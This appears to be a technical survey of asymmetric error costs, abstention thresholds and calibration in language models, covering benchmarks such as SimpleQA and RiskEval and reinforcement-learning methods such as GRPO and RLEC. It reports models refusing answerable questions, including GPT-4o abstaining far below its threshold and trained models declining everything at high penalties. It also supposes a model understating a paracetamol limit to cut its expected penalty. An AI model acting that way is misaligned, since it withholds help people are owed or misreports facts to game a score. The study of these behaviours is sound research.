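Many answers are numbers, which can be too high or too low. If someone asks a chatbot how long the drive to the airport will take, the best figure to plan with is higher than the average driving time, because arriving late is worse than arriving early. Granger (2001), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, a reprint of a 1969 paper, points out that costs in economics and management are often asymmetric like this, and suggests adding a constant margin to the forecast.

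If costs grow in proportion to the error, we can find the best margin by balancing the two risks. Let each minute of underestimation cost u and each minute of overestimation cost v. Raising the figure by a minute saves u if the drive takes longer than the figure and costs v if it doesn't. If F is the probability that the drive takes no longer than the figure, the two effects balance when u(1 − F) = vF, which gives

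F = u/(u + v).

In *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) derive this rule and show that it holds for any distribution. If the penalty is 4 for each minute of underestimate and 1 for each minute of overestimate, the best estimate is the 80th percentile. For a normal forecast with a mean of 100 minutes and a standard deviation of 10, that is about 108.4 minutes. The average penalty is 14.0 with this estimate and 19.9 with an estimate of 100.

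The 80 percent is also the confidence threshold for λ = 4. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the same number for a yes-or-no classifier whose false positives are penalized four times as heavily as its false negatives. In effect, the best estimate is the shortest time that the chatbot is 80 percent sure the drive won't exceed.

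Costs can also grow faster than the error, since a traveler who is very late misses the flight. The LINEX loss, which Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, credits to Varian's work on assessing real estate, covers this case. If e is the actual value minus the forecast, the loss is proportional to

exp(ae) − ae − 1.

When a is positive, the loss grows almost exponentially for underestimates and almost linearly for overestimates. For a normal forecast with variance σ², the best figure is the mean plus a margin of aσ²/2. Zellner defines the error with the opposite sign, so his formula subtracts the margin. With a = 0.1, the best figure for the airport drive is 105 minutes. If the standard deviation doubles to 20, the best figure rises to 120, because doubling the standard deviation quadruples the margin. Under the four-to-one loss, the margin would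 only double, from 8.4 to 16.8 minutes.

A constant margin like Granger's is therefore right only when the uncertainty is constant. Christoffersen and Diebold show that when the uncertainty is low, a constant margin can be worse than none. In the LINEX example, a margin of 5 minutes is right for a standard deviation of 10 minutes. On a quiet road, where the standard deviation is 3 minutes, the same margin has an average loss of 0.134, compared with 0.046 for no margin. A chatbot that added the same margin to every figure would add too much when the uncertainty is low and too little when it is high.

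The best figure to act on can also mislead people who mistake it for the best estimate. A traveler who hears that the drive takes 108 minutes may add another 8 for safety and so plan with the 95th percentile. A traveler with the reverse costs, for whom being early is worse than being late, needs the 20th percentile, 91.6 minutes, but can't calculate it from 108.4 without knowing the chatbot's uncertainty and the costs it assumed.

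Past errors may not reveal the margin either. Zellner discusses a study in which professional forecasters mostly underestimated inflation and overestimated economic growth. The forecasters may have been irrational, the period may have been unusual, or they may have been right to shift their forecasts because errors in one direction were worse for them. Zellner concludes that the errors alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

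Gneiting argues that anyone who wants a single figure should either tell the forecaster the scoring function in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or a percentile. The chatbot could follow this advice by telling the traveler that the drive takes about 100 minutes on average and that 108 minutes will be enough four times out of five.

The same problem arises if a developer penalizes overstated dose limits more than understated ones. An uncertain model can then reduce its expected penalty by stating a limit below its best estimate. A chatbot that gives the FDA's limit for paracetamol as 3,000 mg instead of 4,000 mg has made a false statement, even though the advice is safer.

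### Separating the decision from the report

An error penalty is an outcome-dependent weight, since a wrong answer counts λ times as much as a right one. Such weights distort probability reports, but the choice between answering and abstaining requires them. When the model makes that choice, it reports no probability that it could exaggerate. It only has to pick the action with the higher expected score, and the penalty is meant to change which action that is.

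A developer can therefore score the stated probability and the decision to answer separately, using a proper score for the probability and an error penalty for the decision. A chatbot with a 70 percent chance of being right about a dose then does best by reporting 70 percent and abstaining. This works as long as the model must report a probability even when it abstains, and a grader checks the answer it would have given. If the model could also avoid the Brier loss by abstaining, it would have a small extra reason to abstain.

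### Costs during training or afterwards

Developers can build the costs into training, or train the model to give honest probabilities and apply the costs afterwards. Elkan recommends the second approach, at least for the two kinds of classifier he studied. When he wrote, people usually built costs into training by changing the mix of examples. Elkan proved that multiplying the number of negative examples by t/(1 − t), which equals λ, makes a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 behave as if its threshold were t. But he argued that this does little for standard Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so extra negative examples only change its estimate of how common negatives are. The rules decision trees use to split data also respond weakly to the mix, and one doesn't respond at all.

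Applying costs afterwards is also more flexible. Silva Filho and colleagues note that once a developer has calibrated a classifier, they can use it with any ratio of costs. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that this suits large models that are too expensive to retrain or that a developer can only reach through an API (a connection to someone else's system). They prove that correcting the calibration and then applying the threshold gives the best decisions possible from the model's stated probabilities alone.

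A calibrated model can still make poor decisions about when to answer. Suppose a chatbot states 80 percent confidence on every dose question, but is right on 95 percent of questions about adults and 65 percent of questions about children. If it gets equal numbers of each, it is perfectly calibrated. With λ = 3 the threshold is 0.75, so it answers everything and scores 0.2 per question. If it answered only the questions about adults, it would score 0.4, averaged over all questions. Recalibrating it would not help, because its stated probabilities don't distinguish the two groups.

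Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, argue for building error costs into training. If the threshold is 0.8, a system only has to determine whether p is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Estimating p exactly is harder than that, and deep networks often do it badly. Charoenphakdee and colleagues therefore train a classifier for each possible answer to predict only whether that answer's probability is above the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* also shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Using a separate threshold for each class gave better results on remote-sensing images.

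A developer could compromise between the two approaches by concentrating on getting probabilities right in the range of thresholds they plan to use, such as 0.9 to 0.99 for doses. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) observe in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a classifier can support the best decisions at a threshold even if its probabilities are wrong elsewhere, provided they fall on the correct side of the threshold.

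When the penalty for a wrong answer is high, even a few grading errors can stop a model from answering. Tripathi and Hemachandra (2019) show in *Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise* that if a fraction ρ of the training labels are wrong at random, a threshold of t on the noisy labels acts like a threshold of (t − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ) on the true ones. A threshold of 0.5 stays the same. If 5 percent of the grades are wrong, a threshold of 0.9 becomes 0.94, and a threshold of 0.99 becomes 1.04, which no probability can exceed. In that last case, even an answer that is certain to be right has an expected score of 0.95 − 99 × 0.05 = −4, so the model scores best by never answering. Grading errors would also distort probabilities learned from the same labels, but a developer could correct those later with a smaller set of carefully checked answers.

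For chatbots, applying the costs afterwards seems the better default, because the same question can have different stakes for different people and nobody can retrain the model for each person. However, a chatbot that only writes text has no separate step for comparing p with t. Somebody has to add that step or train the model to abstain on its own, as in the experiments with reinforcement learning.

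### One predictor for many costs

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, asked when a developer can ignore error costs during training. They call a predictor an omnipredictor if, for every loss in some family, people can treat its outputs as true probabilities and do about as well as the best rule for that loss in a chosen comparison class, even if the rule's designer knew the loss in advance.

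Ordinary calibration isn't enough, because a simple rule that answers questions about adults and declines those about children would beat the chatbot that claims 80 percent confidence on every dose question. Gopalan and colleagues proved that a stronger condition, multicalibration, suffices for a broad family of convex losses. A multicalibrated predictor is calibrated within each of many overlapping groups, such as questions about children, questions about antibiotics and questions about both. The guarantee doesn't protect against differences that no rule in the comparison class can detect. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest multicalibration as a less resource-intensive alternative to fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples), and found that it led to better decisions than calibration alone.

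Evaluations can also cover many error costs. Flores and colleagues criticize accuracy for assuming one fixed threshold. The area under the ROC curve, a popular alternative in medicine, covers all thresholds. But it measures how well a perfectly calibrated version of the classifier would do, so it can make a badly calibrated one look reliable. Flores and colleagues propose averaging the cost of errors over a limited range of conditions that clinicians consider realistic.

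The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested on GPT-5 shows why a range for λ can be enough. The safeguard lost some right answers but avoided many more wrong ones, so the score for 100 questions is 49 − 44λ without it and 42 − 14λ with it. The score is better with the safeguard whenever λ is above about 0.23, so people who disagree about whether λ should be 1 or 9 can still agree that it helps. But when λ is above 3, both scores are negative, and a program that declined every question would do better.

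### Importance weights in large networks

An importance weight doesn't change the best answer to a question, but developers might hope that it will make a network learn more about heavily weighted questions. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) found that weights changed what their image classifiers did early in training but mattered less as training went on. Some common techniques, such as penalizing large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect but gave no obvious way to control its size.

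The networks could fit nearly all their training examples. Once a network gets an example right with near certainty, its loss on that example is close to zero, so multiplying the loss by nine adds almost nothing.

Ke Alexander Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the problem to the shape of the usual loss. When a network favors the right answer by a large margin m, the log loss shrinks like exp(−m), and multiplying it by 9 has the same effect as reducing m by about 2.2, which hardly matters. If the loss shrinks like 1/m instead, multiplying it by 9 is like dividing m by 9, which matters however large m becomes. They showed that losses that shrink more slowly in this way can restore the effect of the weights.

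Weights don't always lose their effect under the log loss, either. The pneumonia classifiers that Caplin and colleagues trained followed their weights closely, probably because nobody can predict those labels perfectly from an X-ray. A language model can't predict every next word perfectly in pretraining, so weights on medical text may keep much of their effect. Weights seem more likely to lose their effect when a developer fine-tunes a model for many passes over a small set of questions.

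### How much data a threshold costs

The answer-or-abstain rule takes p as given, but a model has to learn from examples both what to answer and when to abstain. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, worked out how the amount of data needed depends on the threshold. The analysis covers yes-or-no questions, assumes the training examples contain no errors, and considers the worst case over possible sets of questions.

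Jiang measures how far a model falls short of a perfect score. An abstention falls short by 1 point and an error by 1 + λ, which is 2 points at t = 0.5 and 10 at t = 0.9. A model that never abstains therefore needs about five times as many examples at t = 0.9 to get equally close to a perfect score. Abstaining can reduce the shortfall by a factor of at most (1 + λ)/2, and it does not reduce it for thresholds up to 0.5.

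Abstaining helps most when the model has to learn a table of unrelated facts. In the worst case, the model has an even chance of guessing an unseen fact correctly, so the expected loss is (1 + λ)/2 for guessing and 1 for abstaining. Abstaining therefore divides the shortfall by 1, 2 or 5 at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The shortfall with abstention equals the expected share of questions about unseen facts, however large the penalty is. Raising the penalty on such facts thus requires no extra data, provided the model knows which facts it has seen.

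Abstaining helps much less when a rule has a few exceptions. Suppose at most a handful of the drug pairs on a list interact dangerously. "No interaction" is probably the right answer for a pair the model hasn't seen, but a mistake costs 1 + λ. In the worst case, the exceptions are just common enough that answering this way costs as much on average as abstaining. Jiang shows that abstaining then reduces the shortfall by less than a factor of 2 if the list is long and there are enough examples. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1 + λ, so moving the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 takes about ten times as many. A developer who sets a very high penalty for missed drug interactions may therefore need far more data about them, because the model can't make up for missing examples by abstaining more often.

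## Tests: do models answer less when told that errors cost more?

A model that maximized its expected score would abstain more often when a wrong answer loses more points. Researchers test whether models do this by stating the error penalty in the prompt. Some models abstain more as the penalty rises, while others hardly change. At high penalties, most of the models tested answered so many hard questions wrongly that they would have scored higher by declining every question.

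### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues call a question an open rubric if it includes the rules for scoring errors and abstentions. For example, a question might end with a note that a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50 percent likely to be right. If wrong answers lose no points, the note might be an instruction to give a best guess.

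They state the penalty to avoid judging how severe each error is. They point out that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is not enough to determine how many points to assign. If a benchmark's hidden penalty doesn't match how serious errors really are, an overconfident or overcautious model can outscore one that handles uncertainty well. When the penalty is stated, the model can adjust its guessing, as students do when they know how an exam is marked.

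Kalai and colleagues concede that a test with a hidden penalty is closer to ordinary use, since users rarely state one. They add that hidden penalties suited to each context could test whether a model can judge severity for itself, which a rubric that states the penalty can't do. If a chatbot declines a dose question marked λ = 9, we learn that it responds to a stated penalty, but not whether it would have recognized the stakes on its own.

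### Four models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions that they also used to test their safeguard. They asked each question without a scoring rule and with open rubrics for λ = 0, 1, 3 and 9. They wrote the rule as credit for abstaining, which they considered easier to understand. For λ = 3, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, which gives the same threshold for answering as losing three points for an error.

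They ran every condition with and without the safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. If the rubric doesn't allow abstaining, the model picks the better of its two answers. The table gives the average points per question when an error loses λ points.

| Model | No rule stated, λ = 0 | No rule stated, λ = 1 | Rule stated, λ = 0 | Rule stated, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
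| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with safeguard | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with safeguard | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with safeguard | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| with safeguard | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy when the prompt stated no rule, but it helped every model at every penalty when the prompt did state one. A developer who used open rubrics would therefore have a reason to adopt it.

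The models also responded to the rule itself. Without the safeguard, stating the one-point penalty raised all four models' scores, and in all cases but one the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But they didn't abstain enough, and all four scored below zero without the safeguard at λ = 3 and λ = 9. A negative score means fewer than 75 percent of the answers a model gave were right at λ = 3, and fewer than 90 percent at λ = 9. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence. The models may have overestimated their chances of being right, or they may have estimated them well and failed to apply the threshold. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

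A simple instruction can change the models' behavior a lot. GPT-5 mini declined 63 percent of the SimpleQA questions when the prompt gave no rule and 1.5 percent when it was told never to abstain. However, a model can follow that instruction without estimating any probabilities.

### Penalties up to 100

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded much less to a stated penalty. In their test, RiskEval, they tell the model that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns 0, and they ask it to report its confidence with its answer. They tried penalties from 0.1 to 100 on ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard academic questions; GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test; and GSM8K, a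 set of school math problems.

At λ = 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 percent sure. Wang and colleagues report that the models still answered almost every question, even on HLE, where they were usually wrong. The models' stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

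Wang and colleagues then decided for the models whether to answer, counting an answer as an abstention if the reported confidence was below the threshold λ/(1 + λ). The table shows four results on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, which keeps the largest penalties from dominating the average.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score for its own decisions | Score with the rule applied |
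|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

GPT-5 nano's gain probably comes from declining almost every question. The thresholds are all above 0.9 and its average confidence was about 0.5, so the rule would turn most of its answers into abstentions. Declining every question scores 0, and none of the ten models scored higher on HLE at these penalties, with or without the rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept losing points because it was often very confident in wrong answers.

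GPQA Diamond gives better evidence that the confidence reports are useful. Averaged over all penalties, the rule raised GPT-5 nano's score there from 0.156 to 0.264, compared with the score of 0 for declining every question. On the easy GSM8K problems, the rule lowered its score from 0.434 to 0.425, because GPT-5 nano was right more often than its confidence reports implied and the rule discarded correct answers.

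### Does confidence affect the decision?

RiskEval suggests that a model's confidence has little to do with whether it answers, but Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a strong connection. They made 1,000 SimpleQA questions multiple-choice, with four options each, and had GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen answer all of them. They estimated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the options. Then they asked the questions again, adding a fifth option to abstain and a warning that some questions might have no right answer.

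GPT-4o abstained on 57 percent of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it abstained on far better than their difficulty did. To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's internal activity. They measured the average difference in activity between questions Gemma was confident about and questions it wasn't, then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma worked on new questions. Gemma abstained on 28 percent of questions without the intervention, 66.5 percent when pushed toward low confidence, and 7 percent when pushed toward high confidence.

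In the last part of the study, they told the models to estimate their chance of being right without writing it down, and to abstain if it was below a threshold between 0 and 100 percent. All four models abstained more at higher thresholds, but most weighed their confidence wrongly against the threshold. For each point of added confidence, the threshold at which a model starts abstaining should rise by one point. It rose by 1.80 points for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma therefore gave its confidence too little weight. When it was 30 points more confident on one question than on another, the threshold at which it started abstaining was only about 20 points higher.

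GPT-4o was also too cautious overall. When it was 80 percent confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46 percent. Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that it abstained on 47 percent of questions at a threshold of 10 percent. With four options, the best guess has at least a 25 percent chance of being right, so GPT-4o should have answered every question.

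Gemma's result depended on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100 percent. Gemma can therefore follow a threshold with some prompts, but it may fail to do so with many other reasonable ones.

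### Why the results differ

The four studies varied the price of an error in different ways:

| Study | Models | Questions | Price in the prompt | Abstention as the price rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Four leading models | SimpleQA | Credit for abstaining | Rises, with one exception |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten, including GPT-5 mini | HLE, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K | Points lost for errors | Hardly changes |
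| Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o and three open models | SimpleQA as multiple choice | A confidence threshold, no points | Rises |
| Moon | Twelve versions of small open models | TriviaQA, PopQA | Credit for abstaining | Falls slightly |

The first two studies disagree less than their abstention rates suggest. Kalai and colleagues looked at whether abstention rises at all, and a small rise is easier to detect with 4,326 questions than with the 128 HLE questions that RiskEval used at each penalty. Both studies found that models lose points at high penalties by answering hard questions they should decline. They still disagree about whether models respond to the penalty, which could be due to differences in the wording, the questions or the models.

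Offering credit for abstaining should have the same effect as taking points away for errors, and Kalai and colleagues found similar performance with both in a small check. But Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found that GPT-5 mini responds very differently to the two. They used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects, and made the model guess after each abstention to see whether it would have been right.

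When a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0.4, GPT-5 mini abstained on 48 percent of the questions it would have got wrong. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 raises the confidence above which the model should answer from 0.70 to 0.994, but it abstained on 47 percent of those questions. Raising the credit for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased the share to 78 percent. At that credit, abstaining scores more than a right answer, so the model should never answer, but it still answered 68 percent of the questions it would have got right. Multiplying all the scores by the same number changed little, as expected, because it doesn't change when the model should answer.

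Larger penalties thus didn't make GPT-5 mini abstain more in either RiskEval or PopQA, although the questions were different. RiskEval's flat results are probably due in part to its giving no credit for abstaining. That can't be the whole explanation, because Moon's models didn't abstain more when the credit was larger. Moon used the wording of Kalai and colleagues on twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered their abstention by 5.5 percentage points. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20 percent of questions with the credit wording and 24 percent when Moon stated the rule as points lost.

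Moon got a far larger effect by adding a line that told the models to reply with only their answer or "I abstain". Abstention at the 0.75 threshold rose from 20 to 91 percent. With this line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. A researcher who tested only one threshold could easily have mistaken the 91 percent for a careful response to the penalty. Abstention had little room to rise further in these models, but it rose by at most 3.4 points even in four others that started between 38 and 63 percent.

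The missing line doesn't explain RiskEval's result, because its prompt already offered "ABSTAIN" as a reply. The prompt also called the model an expert test-taker and asked for its best answer, which may have encouraged guessing. Both versions of the prompt included this wording, so the experiment can't isolate its effect.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, also found that instructions matter more than the size of the penalty. They removed the right option from multiple-choice math questions, so a model could only abstain or choose a wrong answer. When warned that every option might be wrong, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option on 13.1, 12.8 and 13.2 percent of the questions it had consistently solved with the right option present, at penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2. With the scoring rule alone, its rate at a penalty of 1 was 23.5 percent. The warning cut Gemini 3 Flash's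 rate from 31.2 to 9.1 percent.

However, this is a weak test of whether models respond to the size of a penalty. A right answer earned 4 points, so these penalties only raise the confidence threshold for answering from 0.11 to 0.33. A model that gave its top option a 40 percent chance should have chosen it under all three penalties.

Moon partly tested whether the questions explain the difference in results. On 200 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, none of the four finished models abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. The difference from the results of Kalai and colleagues therefore seems to come mostly from the models, which were much smaller in Moon's test. For RiskEval, the questions remain a plausible explanation. Models may be better at detecting that they lack a name than that a long calculation has gone wrong. Settling this would require giving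 the same models both kinds of question with both wordings.

### Knowing the probability and using it

A model can't follow a threshold in the prompt if it can't estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Moon therefore showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain under a stated threshold. On a scale where 1 means always following the threshold and 0 means ignoring it, the small models averaged 0.04, or 0.18 when the prompt described an unnamed quiz question instead of a real one. Some of them relied partly on their own assessment of the answer instead of the probability Moon gave them, so the test doesn't perfectly isolate how well they compare that probability with the threshold.

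Two larger open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. Yet when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points, so being able to compare two numbers in a prompt evidently isn't enough to make a model abstain much more at a higher threshold.

Splitting the decision into steps may help. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions under four scoring rules, ranging from +8 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one to +1 and −8. In Moon's summary, leading models refused more often as the penalty grew but fell short of the best policy. They chose better when the researchers had them answer, estimate their confidence and work out the expected score in separate steps.

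Developers can also apply the threshold outside the model, as Wang and colleagues did. Moon asked each model how likely its answer was to be right, corrected these probabilities using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers above the threshold. The share of questions answered then fell as the threshold rose, as it should, from 46 percent at 0.5 to 17 percent at 0.75 and 4 percent at 0.9. At 0.5, this method clearly outscored the prompt with the "I abstain" line, which led the models to answer only 7 percent of questions. At 0.75, their scores did not clearly differ.

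The correction has to be fitted on questions similar to those it will be used on. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, the models answered 29 percent of questions at the 0.75 threshold and scored worse than if they had declined them all. Similarly, a correction to a chatbot's confidence that was fitted on questions about common medicines could fail on questions about rare ones.

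### Newer models

The newest models in these studies are Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the evidence on both is limited. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on 79 percent of the questions without a right option, but Kim and Jung tested it with only one penalty, so we can't tell whether a larger one would have changed how often it abstained. As the penalty rose from 0.5 to 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose wrong options on 13.5, 13.6 and then 12.1 percent of the questions it had consistently solved.

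Zong and colleagues also found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite responded weakly to stated payoffs. It improved more when they added five general principles to the prompt, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. A developer could use such principles even when the user doesn't state a penalty for errors. One principle is to take responsibility for the consequences of one's words, but they tested it on factual quiz questions whose stakes they didn't vary, so we can't tell from their results whether it would make a model more careful about a drug dose than about a film date.

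## Training experiments: error penalties in reinforcement learning

Since models often respond weakly to a penalty stated in the prompt, researchers have tried building the penalty into the reward instead. This is harder in practice than in theory, because the most common training algorithm discards the size of the penalty for most questions, and a large penalty can teach a model to refuse questions it could answer. Training the model to report its confidence and applying the penalty only when someone uses the model looks more reliable.

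### How rewards become updates

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes several responses to the same question, often eight, and a grader gives each one a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get each response's "advantage". Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with larger changes for advantages further from zero.

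Dividing by the standard deviation, or group normalization, evens out the size of the updates across questions but also removes most of the information about λ. Suppose a model writes four responses, two right and two wrong. With λ = 1, the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. With λ = 9, the rewards are 1, 1, −9 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. Each reward is 5 above or below the average, so the advantages are again +1 and −1.

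The table gives the advantages for this group and three others.

| Four responses | Advantages at λ = 1 | Advantages at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Two right, two wrong | right +1, wrong −1 | right +1, wrong −1 |
| Two abstentions, two wrong | abstain +1, wrong −1 | abstain +1, wrong −1 |
| One right, three wrong | right +1.73, wrong −0.58 | right +1.73, wrong −0.58 |
| One right, one abstention, two wrong | right +1.51, abstain +0.30, wrong −0.90 | right +1.10, abstain +0.89, wrong −1.00 |

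He, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that the penalty's size doesn't affect the advantages when a group contains only two different rewards. If a share s of the responses gets the higher reward, those responses have an advantage of √((1 − s)/s) and the others have an advantage of −√(s/(1 − s)), neither of which depends on λ. If all the responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The penalty's size matters only in groups with right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, as in the last row. In their training runs, such groups were rare from the start and became rarer.

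Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels an importance weight in every group. If a developer multiplies every reward for a dose question by 9, the standard deviation grows by the same factor. A developer who wants the model to learn more from dose questions would have to include more of them or drop the division. Without the division, the right and wrong answers in a group with two of each have advantages of +1 and −1 at λ = 1, and +5 and −5 at λ = 9.

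### One model for each penalty

The simplest experiments train a model with a single fixed penalty for wrong answers. *TruthRL* (2025) compared two rewards under GRPO. When wrong answers and abstentions got the same reward, the model soon stopped abstaining on almost all questions. When a right answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, the model kept abstaining on some questions. GRPO's reward normalization does little harm in this case because the model only has to learn that abstaining is better than being wrong and worse than being right.

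Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate model for each of several penalties, using a variant of GRPO without the division that they call Reinforced Hesitation. They tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. Trained without a penalty, the model got about 15 percent of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. Trained with a penalty of λ = 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2 percent wrong, and abstained on 5 to 10 percent of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95 percent of the hard ones.

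Larger penalties had less predictable effects. With λ = 10, the model abstained on 97 percent of the easy puzzles after 80 training steps, but on only 10 percent by step 300. With λ = 20, it ended up abstaining on everything.

They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition math problems. Raising the error penalty λ from 0 to 10 during training cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 percent of the problems and raised abstentions from almost none to 34 percent. Scored at λ = 10, the model trained with the penalty earns about 0.35 points per problem and the one trained without it about −0.25, so the training was worthwhile if errors really are that harmful. Scored at λ = 1, the model trained without the penalty would do better, because it answers far more problems correctly.

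A chatbot that answers questions about both films and doses would need several such models and a way to choose between them. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore also trained one model on randomly chosen penalties, which they stated in the prompt. This model abstained only slightly more as the penalty rose, and it didn't match the separate models.

### Putting the threshold in the prompt

Wu, Liu and colleagues had a similar result with GRPO in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026, first released in December 2025). They drew a random threshold t between 0 and 1 for each training question, stated it in the prompt, and set the error penalty to λ = t/(1 − t). The trained model's abstention rate hardly depended on the threshold, though it should have answered nearly everything at t = 0.1 and much less at t = 0.9. It also abstained too often at t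 = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty. They concluded that random thresholds made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

In October 2026, He and colleagues proposed a fix and a different explanation, that group normalization had removed most of the difference between thresholds. When they repeated the experiment, the abstention rates for targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 were again nearly the same. Doubling the responses per question from 8 to 16 didn't help.

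Their method, RLEC, drops the division, but the penalty at t = 0.99 is then 99 points, so a few wrong answers to questions with high targets can dominate the update. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)^b. This factor is an importance weight, so it leaves the confidence threshold at t. The exponent b controls how much the factor shrinks the rewards at high targets. The table gives the rewards for b = 0, which leaves them unchanged, and b = 1. An abstention always earns 0.

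| Target t | Right, b = 0 | Wrong, b = 0 | Right, b = 1 | Wrong, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.90 | 1 | −9 | 0.10 | −0.90 |
| 0.99 | 1 | −99 | 0.01 | −0.99 |

With b = 1, the rewards for a right and a wrong answer differ by exactly 1 at every target, so if a group contains no abstentions, the advantages don't depend on the target once the average is subtracted, even without normalization. The model failed to distinguish the targets when b was fixed at 1. When b was fixed at 0, it distinguished them early, but its abstention rate swung sharply during training. RLEC therefore raises b steadily from 0 to 1, so that the model learns to respond to the target before the updates become gentler.

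They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 30,000 questions. Half were math problems and half came from HotpotQA, where each question comes with documents. They had removed some of the documents needed to answer, so the model sometimes lacked the evidence. As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention across eight tests rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68 to 81 percent. Models trained with the earlier methods hardly changed their behavior as the target rose.

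This is good evidence that one model can learn to respond to a stated threshold. But 81 percent is still below the highest target of 90 percent, and the average hides poor results on obscure facts. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the model's accuracy fell short of its targets by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for a model trained only to be right. A version with 30 billion parameters fell short by 37. Both versions scored worse on this test than a program that declined every question.

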